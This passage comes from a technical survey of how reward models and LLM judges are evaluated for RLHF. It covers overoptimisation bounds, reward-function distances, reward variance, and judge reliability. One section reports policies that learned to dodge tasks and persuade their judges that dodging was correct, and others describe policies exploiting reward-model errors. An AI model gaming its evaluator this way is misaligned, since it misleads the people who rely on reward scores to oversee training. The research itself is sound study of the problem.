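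Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that a better selection method can't avoid the problem entirely. For any method that picks answers using only the starting policy and the reward model, there are cases in which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is now calculated for the good policy one would like to reach. Suppose good answers make up one in 400 of what the starting policy writes, so $C$ is 400, and the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.04. The regret can then be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most reward models with that error will do better than this worst case, but a developer can't tell which case applies from a benchmark that measures only average error or only accuracy.

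Benchmarks also contain few answers with the very high reward-model scores that optimization selects for. In best-of-256 sampling, half of the chosen answers come from the top 0.27% of the reward model's scores. A test set with four of the policy's answers per prompt would include such an answer for only about 1% of prompts. Sampling many answers and having people check the ones that the reward model scores highest would fix this, but each reward model and each policy would then need its own test set.

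A reward model can also learn a cue that predicts quality only for the answers in its data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into a true part and a spurious part whose relation to quality may change between the preference data and use. The paper constructs a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not reveal the problem.

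### Regularisation and pessimism

The KL penalty is the usual form of regularisation, but it limits $C$ only loosely because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to an answer that it used to write once in 100 million times, the KL divergence is only 0.13, less than for best-of-2, but $C$ is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence, which equals $C-1$. Their selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, stops improving past a certain number of samples but doesn't get worse. Ordinary best-of-N got worse in their tests on school mathematics problems.

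Pessimism means assuming the worst about answers with little evidence behind them. The standard maximum-likelihood fit doesn't do this. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with only one comparison between two actions whose true rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the worse one wins that comparison 31% of the time, and the fit can then favour a worse action. A pessimistic estimate, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty, avoids the loss in this example. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) explains that pessimism is hard to apply to neural networks because its guarantee requires bounded rewards, and a neural network's scores may be unbounded.

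### Distances between reward functions

The methods above limit the damage from a bad reward model. Other research tries to detect a bad reward model before training, using a measure of error with a proven limit on regret. A reward model would then pass because of that proof, rather than because similar reward models had trained good policies. This work comes from general reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through states, such as positions in a maze, and collects rewards along the way.

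Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It starts from the fact that two reward functions can look different and still lead to the same best behaviour. One may be a multiple of the other, or it may add a bonus for entering a state and take the bonus back when the agent leaves, which researchers call potential shaping. EPIC first removes any shaping. It then computes Pearson's correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

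$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. $K$ measures coverage. If an optimised policy makes some move 50 times as often as that move appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 50.

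Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. They compared Mirage with two rewards learned from data. The distances below are measured from the true reward and multiplied by 1,000. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance on a random agent's moves | Distance on an expert's moves | Distance on a mixture | Return after training |
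|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Measured on the expert's moves, Mirage is as close to the true reward as the true reward is estimated to be to itself, yet it trains a terrible policy. It is the maze equivalent of reward model A. The mixture of random and expert moves reveals the error because the agent gets around the wall with the expert's help and then wanders towards the remote spot. The expert's moves alone never go there, so even a better distance formula couldn't have found the error from them.

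Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward and not on how much an agent can actually gain or lose. A loss could be small next to the size of the reward and still be everything that was at stake. They define a family of distances, also called STARC, with a stronger guarantee. If the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as high as policy 1, then the true reward lost by moving from policy 1 to policy 2 is at most

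$$U \times (\text{best possible} - \text{worst possible true reward}) \times d$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ a constant for the given environment. A matching lower bound means that a large distance always implies that some such move is costly. The distance is zero only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. The theorem limits the worst case, so correlations still help show what usually happens.

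### Why the distances are hard to use for language models

The distances for reward models A and B depend heavily on the scores and on how much each answer counts. If each score is the answer's place in the ranking and all 100 answers count equally, EPIC gives a distance of 0.17 for A and 0.35 for B, so it favours A, as accuracy does. A STARC distance based on squared differences doubles both numbers and keeps the order. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their constants are large enough to allow for A's failure. For a policy that always writes the same answer, $K$ is 100, and EPIC's bound then permits a loss much larger than the whole scale.

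The problem gets worse with more answers. If A makes the same mistake among $n$ answers, the STARC distance is $\sqrt{12/(n+1)}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while full optimisation still picks the worst answer. $U$ must therefore grow at least as fast as the square root of $n$. Pan and colleagues note that the number of possible token sequences is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sequence length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and answers of 50 tokens, that is $10^{250}$, so the guarantee is not useful at any distance we could realistically measure.

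STARC also permits a distance based on the largest disagreement instead of an average. This distance is 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, which is the right order. But finding the largest disagreement requires checking every possible answer or knowing which ones to check.

Both distances also require the true reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers mostly use reward models when they don't know the true reward, so they can't compare the two directly. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one reward model on a very large set of human judgements and measuring the others against it, as a stand-in for the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so a reward model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. Researchers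 would still have to estimate that second distance, and comparisons between answers give only a ranking, not the numerical rewards the formula needs.

Estimating a distance from samples adds error too. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose actual distance was zero. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they might help compare reward models even where they can't provide a guarantee.

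### Limited optimisation as a defence of accuracy

Defenders of accuracy can reply that nobody optimises a policy fully. Developers stop early, use a small N or add a KL penalty, so the policy stays close to the kind of answers on which they measured accuracy. Consistent with this, A beats B at N = 2, and Malik and colleagues found a high correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results.

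A KL penalty protects better against a bad answer when the starting policy rarely writes it. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the starting policy writes an answer with probability $p$, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\tau$ writes it with probability at most $p\,e^{1/\tau}$. For a one-in-a-million answer and $\tau = 0.1$, this limit is 2.2%. With $\tau = 0.05$, the formula gives a value above 1, so it guarantees no protection.

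*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* contains a similar result for policy-gradient training in a simplified setting. Wrong rewards hardly change the trained policy if the answers that receive them have a probability below some threshold, but this threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A rare error that is harmless in a short run can therefore matter in a long one.

Errors without a fixed upper limit are more dangerous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where enormous values are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then gain a very high score by giving a little probability to a few answers. This barely increases its KL divergence, so a KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The reward models tested in the paper had light tails, which is reassuring because the paper proves that light-tailed errors don't cause overoptimisation if they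 are independent of quality.

But Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimisation, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes to reward-model errors that depend on the quality of the answer. For example, the errors could vary widely for mediocre answers and be zero for good ones. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

Wen and colleagues tested the reply directly by repeating PPO with different KL penalties. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with one of 0.10. The correlation rose with a penalty, as expected, but the improvement is uncertain because their main experiment, also without a penalty, gave 0.61. The penalty also made accuracy a worse guide to the single best reward model. They measured this by ranking the policy trained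 with the most accurate reward model and averaging the reciprocal of its rank, so 1 would mean that it always came first. The average fell from 0.52 without a penalty to 0.38 with a penalty of 0.10.

So the reply holds when optimisation is mild, the worst errors are rare and limited in size, and the test answers resemble those that the policy will write. A developer can keep optimisation mild, but this can limit the gain in quality. In the example with 100 answers, average quality with A peaks at 82.8, at N = 9, and B exceeds that from N = 6 onwards.

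## Accurate reward models that give too weak a signal

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a poor policy. If its scores for different answers are too close together, the policy barely changes during training. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of these gaps because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

Take a policy that can give only two answers to a prompt, one good and one bad. It has an adjustable number for each, called a logit, and writes the good answer with probability $p = e^{\theta_g}/(e^{\theta_g}+e^{\theta_b})$. If the answers earn rewards $r_g$ and $r_b$, the average reward is $p\,r_g+(1-p)\,r_b$, and its gradient with respect to the good answer's logit is

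$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_g-r_b)$$

Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a probability of 50%. A reward model that scores the good answer 1 and the bad answer 0 gives a gradient of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 gives a gradient of 0.005. Both reward models have an accuracy of 100%, but with a learning rate of 0.1, the policy needs about 66 updates to reach 90% good answers with the first and about 3,300 with the second.

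### What GRPO's division repairs

Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. When GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the two reward models train the policy equally fast.

The division can't help when every answer in a group has the same score, because every difference from the average is then zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Such ties are common when rewards can only be 0 or 1. If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, all $n$ answers in a group get the same reward with probability $p^n+(1-p)^n$. With eight answers, this is under 1% at $p=0.5$, but 66% at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$.

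The division also amplifies noise. If two equally good answers score 0.501 and 0.499, their scores also become +1 and −1, and training pushes the policy towards one of them for no reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that multiplying all rewards by a constant can amplify noise too, because when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise. In preliminary experiments, this scaling didn't change the results.

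### Reward variance and the speed of training

In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported an "accuracy paradox", in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers an explanation based on reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ among the answers that the policy itself gives to one prompt:

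$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap in reward between two answers drawn from the policy. In the two-answer example, it is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second.

The paper's main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount. This minimum is proportional to

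$$\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it 10 times longer. The theorem covers any measure of reward, including the true one, and holds with or without a KL penalty. It was already known that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient can't recover quickly, because the higher derivatives are small as well.

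The theorem gives only a lower limit on training time, so the actual slowdown can be larger. In the two-answer example, the variance falls by a factor of 2,500, which raises this limit about 14-fold, but training takes 50 times as long. The paper proves a stronger limit for policies with a separate logit for every answer, as in that example. This limit uses the square root instead of the cube root, which gives exactly the factor of 50. Both results assume exact gradients and very small updates.

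Two further results compare reward models directly. They apply only to policies with a separate logit for every answer.

- For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to one excellent answer and ranks all the others backwards. With 100 answers its accuracy can be as low as 2%. It is the mirror image of reward model A, which was 98% accurate and led the policy to the worst answer.
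- The better of two reward models can depend on the policy. Suppose each gives a score of 1 to a single excellent answer and −1 to everything else, but they pick different answers. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the second once in 10,000 times has a reward variance of 0.36 with one reward model and 0.0004 with the other. A policy with the opposite habits would learn quickly from the other one.

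Neither problem affects best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. The paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### An experiment with six reward models

To test the theory, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. It trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, with a different mix of pairs from the policy's own answers and from UltraFeedback for each model. A sixth, artificial model used ArmoRM's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt correct.

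Each reward model then supplied the rewards for three separate training runs of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. The runs used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other sampled answers and doesn't divide the difference by the spread of the scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
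|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Artificial | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |

Each reward model's scores were first rescaled to have a total variance of 1 over 5,000 answers, 10 for each of 500 prompts, so the variances are comparable and can be read as shares of the total. Only about 26% of the variation in ArmoRM's scores is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which gives a policy no information about which answer to prefer.

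The next table shows how well each property of the six reward models correlated with the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of the two accuracies | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of that figure and reward variance | 0.94 | 0.83 |

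Reward variance correlates more strongly with results after training than accuracy does, and the two combined correlate most strongly. But with six reward models, the interval around the correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98, and neither of the two highest Spearman coefficients reaches the 0.886 needed for significance.

The artificial reward model also strongly affects the correlations. The published Spearman coefficients fit only one order of results, from best to worst: 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, artificial, 0%. Without the artificial model, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the other five identically, so both have a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the results. The evidence that variance adds information beyond this accuracy therefore comes from a reward model with almost no signal on half of the prompts. GRPO would largely correct this weakness, because it rescales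 each prompt's scores separately. The paper repeated one experiment with GRPO, but it was the one with public reward models, described below.

The low correlation for UltraFeedback accuracy doesn't have this weakness, because it is still negative, at −0.30, among the five trained reward models. The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers and gave the smallest improvement of all. A benchmark that uses other models' answers would have ranked it first of the five.

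Training directly on the true reward also raised it more slowly at first than training on some reward models that imitate it. That advantage may not last, because in longer runs with these models the true reward levels off sooner and can fall. Variance is therefore mainly useful for predicting the results of short training runs.

### The same reward model with different policies

The paper also tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that raised true reward the most varied by policy, and it was not always the most accurate one.

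*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports a more extreme case. InternLM2's 1.8B reward model agreed with the true reward on 82.8% of the test pairs. Of 13 reward models, it gave the largest gain for the policy OLMo-2-1B-SFT (0.28) and the smallest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct far worse, with a fall of 1.95, while the other 12 reward models all improved that policy. Reward variance may not be the cause, but no score that ignores the policy could have predicted all three results.

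### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Low reward variance slows training even when the reward model makes no ranking errors. Some ranking errors also slow training, while others speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts errors by their effect on true reward during training.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
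| A bad answer gets a middling score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Helpful |

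The categories follow from how the logits change. In the simplest setting, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its score minus the policy's average score, with the subtraction done first. If an answer scores below the average, its logit falls. The average only rises during training, so the answer stays below it, and many errors among low-scoring answers therefore do no harm to training.

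Some reward model errors help by keeping the policy from moving to a mediocre answer first. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.37 and the best answer's at only 0.014. As the policy moves to the mediocre answer, its average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer then has a small advantage and a tiny probability, so its logit grows very slowly. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit grows, at a rate of 0.020. The paper proves that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

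The proof assumes that changing one answer's logit doesn't change the others. In a real language model, the logits of similar answers rise and fall together. If the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, rewarding it can help the policy reach the best one, and the low score would then be a mistake.

### Harm-aware accuracy

The paper uses these categories to change how it counts accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, a worse answer outscoring the better one does not count as an error if every worse answer in the test item scores below the reward model's average for the policy's own answers to that prompt. The paper estimates this average from 10 samples.

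Suppose a reward model scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 2.5. If the policy's answers average 3.1, training pushes the policy away from both, and the item counts as correct. If they average 2.2, training pushes it towards the worse answer, and the item counts as wrong. The same reward model can therefore get different harm-aware scores with different policies.

The table compares the two measures for three of the paper's four policies, each trained with the same 13 reward models. The figures are calculated from the published results. Regret is again the share of the available gain lost by choosing the top-scoring reward model.

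| Policy | Spearman, ordinary | Spearman, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware | Average regret, random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% | 14% |

Harm-aware accuracy helps with both Llama policies, where its top scorer was also the best choice. With OLMo it barely changes the correlation, and its top scorer is a worse choice than the average random pick. (The 54% for the smaller Llama policy is so high mainly because of the one reward model that ruined it.)

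The correlations are weak partly because of the choice of reward models. Their ordinary accuracies lie between 78% and 86%, and with 500 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two points. This narrow range and the noise both lower the correlation. The paper's explanation is that rankings contain little information about the true reward and that test sets often lack the relevant prompts and answers. When it measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative and regret was high, even with the harm-aware version.

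The paper also tried giving less weight to items whose answers the policy rarely writes, since errors on those items should be harmless. This didn't consistently help.

### Ties in the scores of judges

Ties are a particular problem with judges, which often score answers on a coarse scale. For example, if a judge decides whether an answer meets each of five equally weighted criteria in a rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria met, only six different rewards are possible.

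*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all answers have the same reward. In the paper's example, six of eight answers have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 54%, but the group isn't uniform. After GRPO normalizes the rewards, the six tied answers each get +0.47, the answer with 0.6 gets −0.28 and the answer with 0 gets −2.56. The policy mostly learns to avoid the answer with 0, and it learns nothing about which of the six tied answers is best.

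Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger still, graded the trained models on two tests per subject. They measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

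| Effect of ratings compared with true-or-false verdicts | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | Lower in 4 of 4 settings |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Lower in 4 of 4 settings |
| Results of the trained policy | Better in 3 of 8 comparisons | Better in 7 of 8 comparisons |

Choosing between the two formats by accuracy would have been a mistake with either judge. The larger judge's less accurate verdicts trained better policies, and with the smaller judge, accuracy usually rose but results were more often worse.

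Fewer ties don't fully explain the results, because ratings reduced ties with both judges. A finer scale probably helps only if the judge can tell the extra levels apart, and a 3-billion-parameter judge may not be able to. The effects are also small. With the larger judge, ratings raised scores by an average of 0.011, while the policies' scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.59. Seven wins out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because the eight comparisons come from only four pairs of training setups.

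The order of the judge's output also mattered. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the smaller judge. It also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, so accuracy and training results broadly agreed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes the critique first, it can make a mistake there and then base its verdict on it. Ties can't explain the advantage of giving the verdict first, since no order consistently reduced them.

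Adding reward levels avoids many ties, but it can also do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave nothing unless the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, half-credit could leave the policy stuck at a reward of 0.5, meeting only the easy constraint. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depends on sampling enough fully correct answers early in training.

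### High variance without accuracy

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, because a model that scores bad answers well above good ones also has high variance. Swapping the scores of 1 and 0 in the two-answer example leaves the variance at 0.25, but the policy then learns to write the bad answer as fast as it would have learned to write the good one.

The objection is right, and a short calculation shows how accuracy and variance combine. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of $n$ answers and starts out equally likely to write any of them. True reward then initially rises at the rate

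$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_{\text{true}}}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation between the reward model's scores and the true rewards, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ are their standard deviations. The reward model affects the direction through $\rho$ and the speed through $\sigma_r$. One with a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 0.6 starts faster than one with 0.9 and 0.2. If the correlation is negative, a larger spread only makes the policy worse sooner. GRPO sets the spread to 1 wherever scores differ, which leaves the correlation among the policy's own answers as the main thing that matters.

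The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Policies trained on it gained the most by its own scores but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. It did better in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, where it came second with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo and third with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, despite having the lowest accuracy of the 13 reward models. High variance may therefore make up for low accuracy in some setups, but not reliably.

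High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training. In the example with the mediocre answer, the true reward starts with a variance of 0.70 and the reward with the helpful error starts with only 0.04, yet the policy trained on the second reward reaches the best answer sooner. The true reward's variance collapses once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer, which a single measurement before training can't detect.

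Low variance could also help explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-N but badly in PPO. Measuring the variance of their scores on the Tülu policy's answers would test this. It takes about 5,000 scores per reward model and no training, but anyone using a different policy would have to measure the variance again.

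## Language-model judges that test well and train badly

Developers hoped that judges would be harder to exploit than reward models that only output a number, because a judge can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. In experiments from 2026, policies also exploited judges, and a judge's accuracy on a fixed test often did not predict this.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* compares Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to judge. Their accuracies are almost the same: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human preferences and comments, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations. (These RewardBench 2 figures are for pairs, not sets of four answers.)

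Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer written by another model, and −1 otherwise. It also earned −1 if its answer was much longer than the reference. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and chat, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The two runs used the same settings apart from the judge, so none of the three benchmarks measured whatever made RRM-32B so much worse for training.

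### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*R-Align* looks for the cause of the difference in the judges' reasons. In one of its examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply comforts the user and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. A judge picks the first reply because bullet points are easy to read. The verdict is right and counts fully towards accuracy, but a policy trained on such verdicts could earn reward by adding bullet points to an unkind answer.

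The paper calls this spurious correctness. To measure it, Gemini 3 Pro first wrote reference reasons for every benchmark pair, based on the human comments where these existed and on the correct label otherwise. It then checked whether each judge had named the decisive points in the reference. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and matching reasons:

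$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of right verdicts with wrong reasons})$$

On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The two models' fidelity scores are therefore 30.6% and 44.5%, although their accuracies are less than a percentage point apart.

Fidelity also correlates much more strongly with the average score of the trained policies:

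| Pearson's correlation with policy results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |

These correlations can be reproduced from the published scores using seven judges, if the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. Four of the judges are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version of each model was rewarded for correct verdicts, and the other only when its reasons matched as well.

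| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 (%) | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
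| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | 54.8 (inferred) |

The inferred 54.8 is only 0.9 points above the untrained policy's average of 53.9, so either the collapse undid most of the earlier gains or the figure comes from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse.

Much of fidelity's advantage comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Even with it, Williams' test gives a $t$ of 2.5, below the 2.78 needed for significance with seven judges. The other six judges are all versions of two Qwen3 models. The tuning results are better evidence. At both sizes, tuning the judge on reasons improved the policy by about two points compared with tuning on verdicts alone. But tuning the 14B judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity by over four points, and its policy still came out 0.3 points better, a difference that could easily be noise.

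The score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and did the checking. When Gemini was the judge, only 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct verdicts had the wrong reasons. These were the lowest rates of any judge tested, possibly in part because Gemini was checking its reasons against its own reference. A judge that gave a sound reason missing from that reference would get no credit for it. Human annotators who repeated the check on 53 verdicts mostly agreed with Gemini, but they also compared the judge's reasons with Gemini's reference.

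*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern with its own measure of agreement with human reasons. This measure separated the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the other judges, which accuracy could not clearly do. Training judges only on verdicts lowered their agreement with human reasons, while a reward that also counted reasons raised it from 25% to 37%.

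### Judges that reason before they score

If reasons matter, judges that think at length before scoring might train better policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using scores from the large open model gpt-oss-120b as the true reward. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, either immediately or after reasoning. The reasoning judges generally agreed better with gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning, but the difference was much smaller afterwards.

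The two kinds of judge nevertheless produced very different policies. With judges that answered immediately, the policy's reward kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. With reasoning judges, the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b became very high. Training Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a higher score than training it with a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately.

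But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that avoiding it was the right response. The same answers fooled GPT-4.1, the default judge for the ArenaHard benchmark. On ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

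This judge would have looked like a great success in a correlation study that used either grader to measure the trained policies. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that the judges needed this reasoning to train high-scoring policies. They may have learned some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards. The experiment therefore shows that judges with similar agreement can train very different policies, but not that the reasoning judges trained good ones.

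### Calibration pairs and training pairs

A judge can also test well because the test contains the wrong pairs. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained a small controller to land a simulated spacecraft. The only training signal came from a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which read descriptions of several attempts and ranked them. The craft had to land on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the simulator's ordinary reward ignores. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side.

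In the first trial, all five training runs ended with a craft that crashed every time. An untrained controller almost never lands, so early in training the judge had to compare one crash with another. The descriptions left out speed and whether the legs had touched the ground, so the judge could hardly tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

Yu added the missing details and repeated the experiment. The judge's accuracy rose only from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes and stayed near chance, at 53%, on crashes of almost equal quality. All five runs now learned the requirement, and 97% to 100% of the endings without a crash were on the left. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. During training, the judge agreed with the true ordering on 60% to 69% of pairs.

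The drop from 98% doesn't require the judge to get worse at anything. If pairs of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the total and the judge is right on a share $a_k$ of them, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

The choice of pairs fixes the shares in a benchmark, but in training they depend on the policy and change as it learns. For instance, an equal mix of clearly different crashes and nearly equal ones would give this judge an accuracy of about 65%, even though it hardly ever mistakes left for right.

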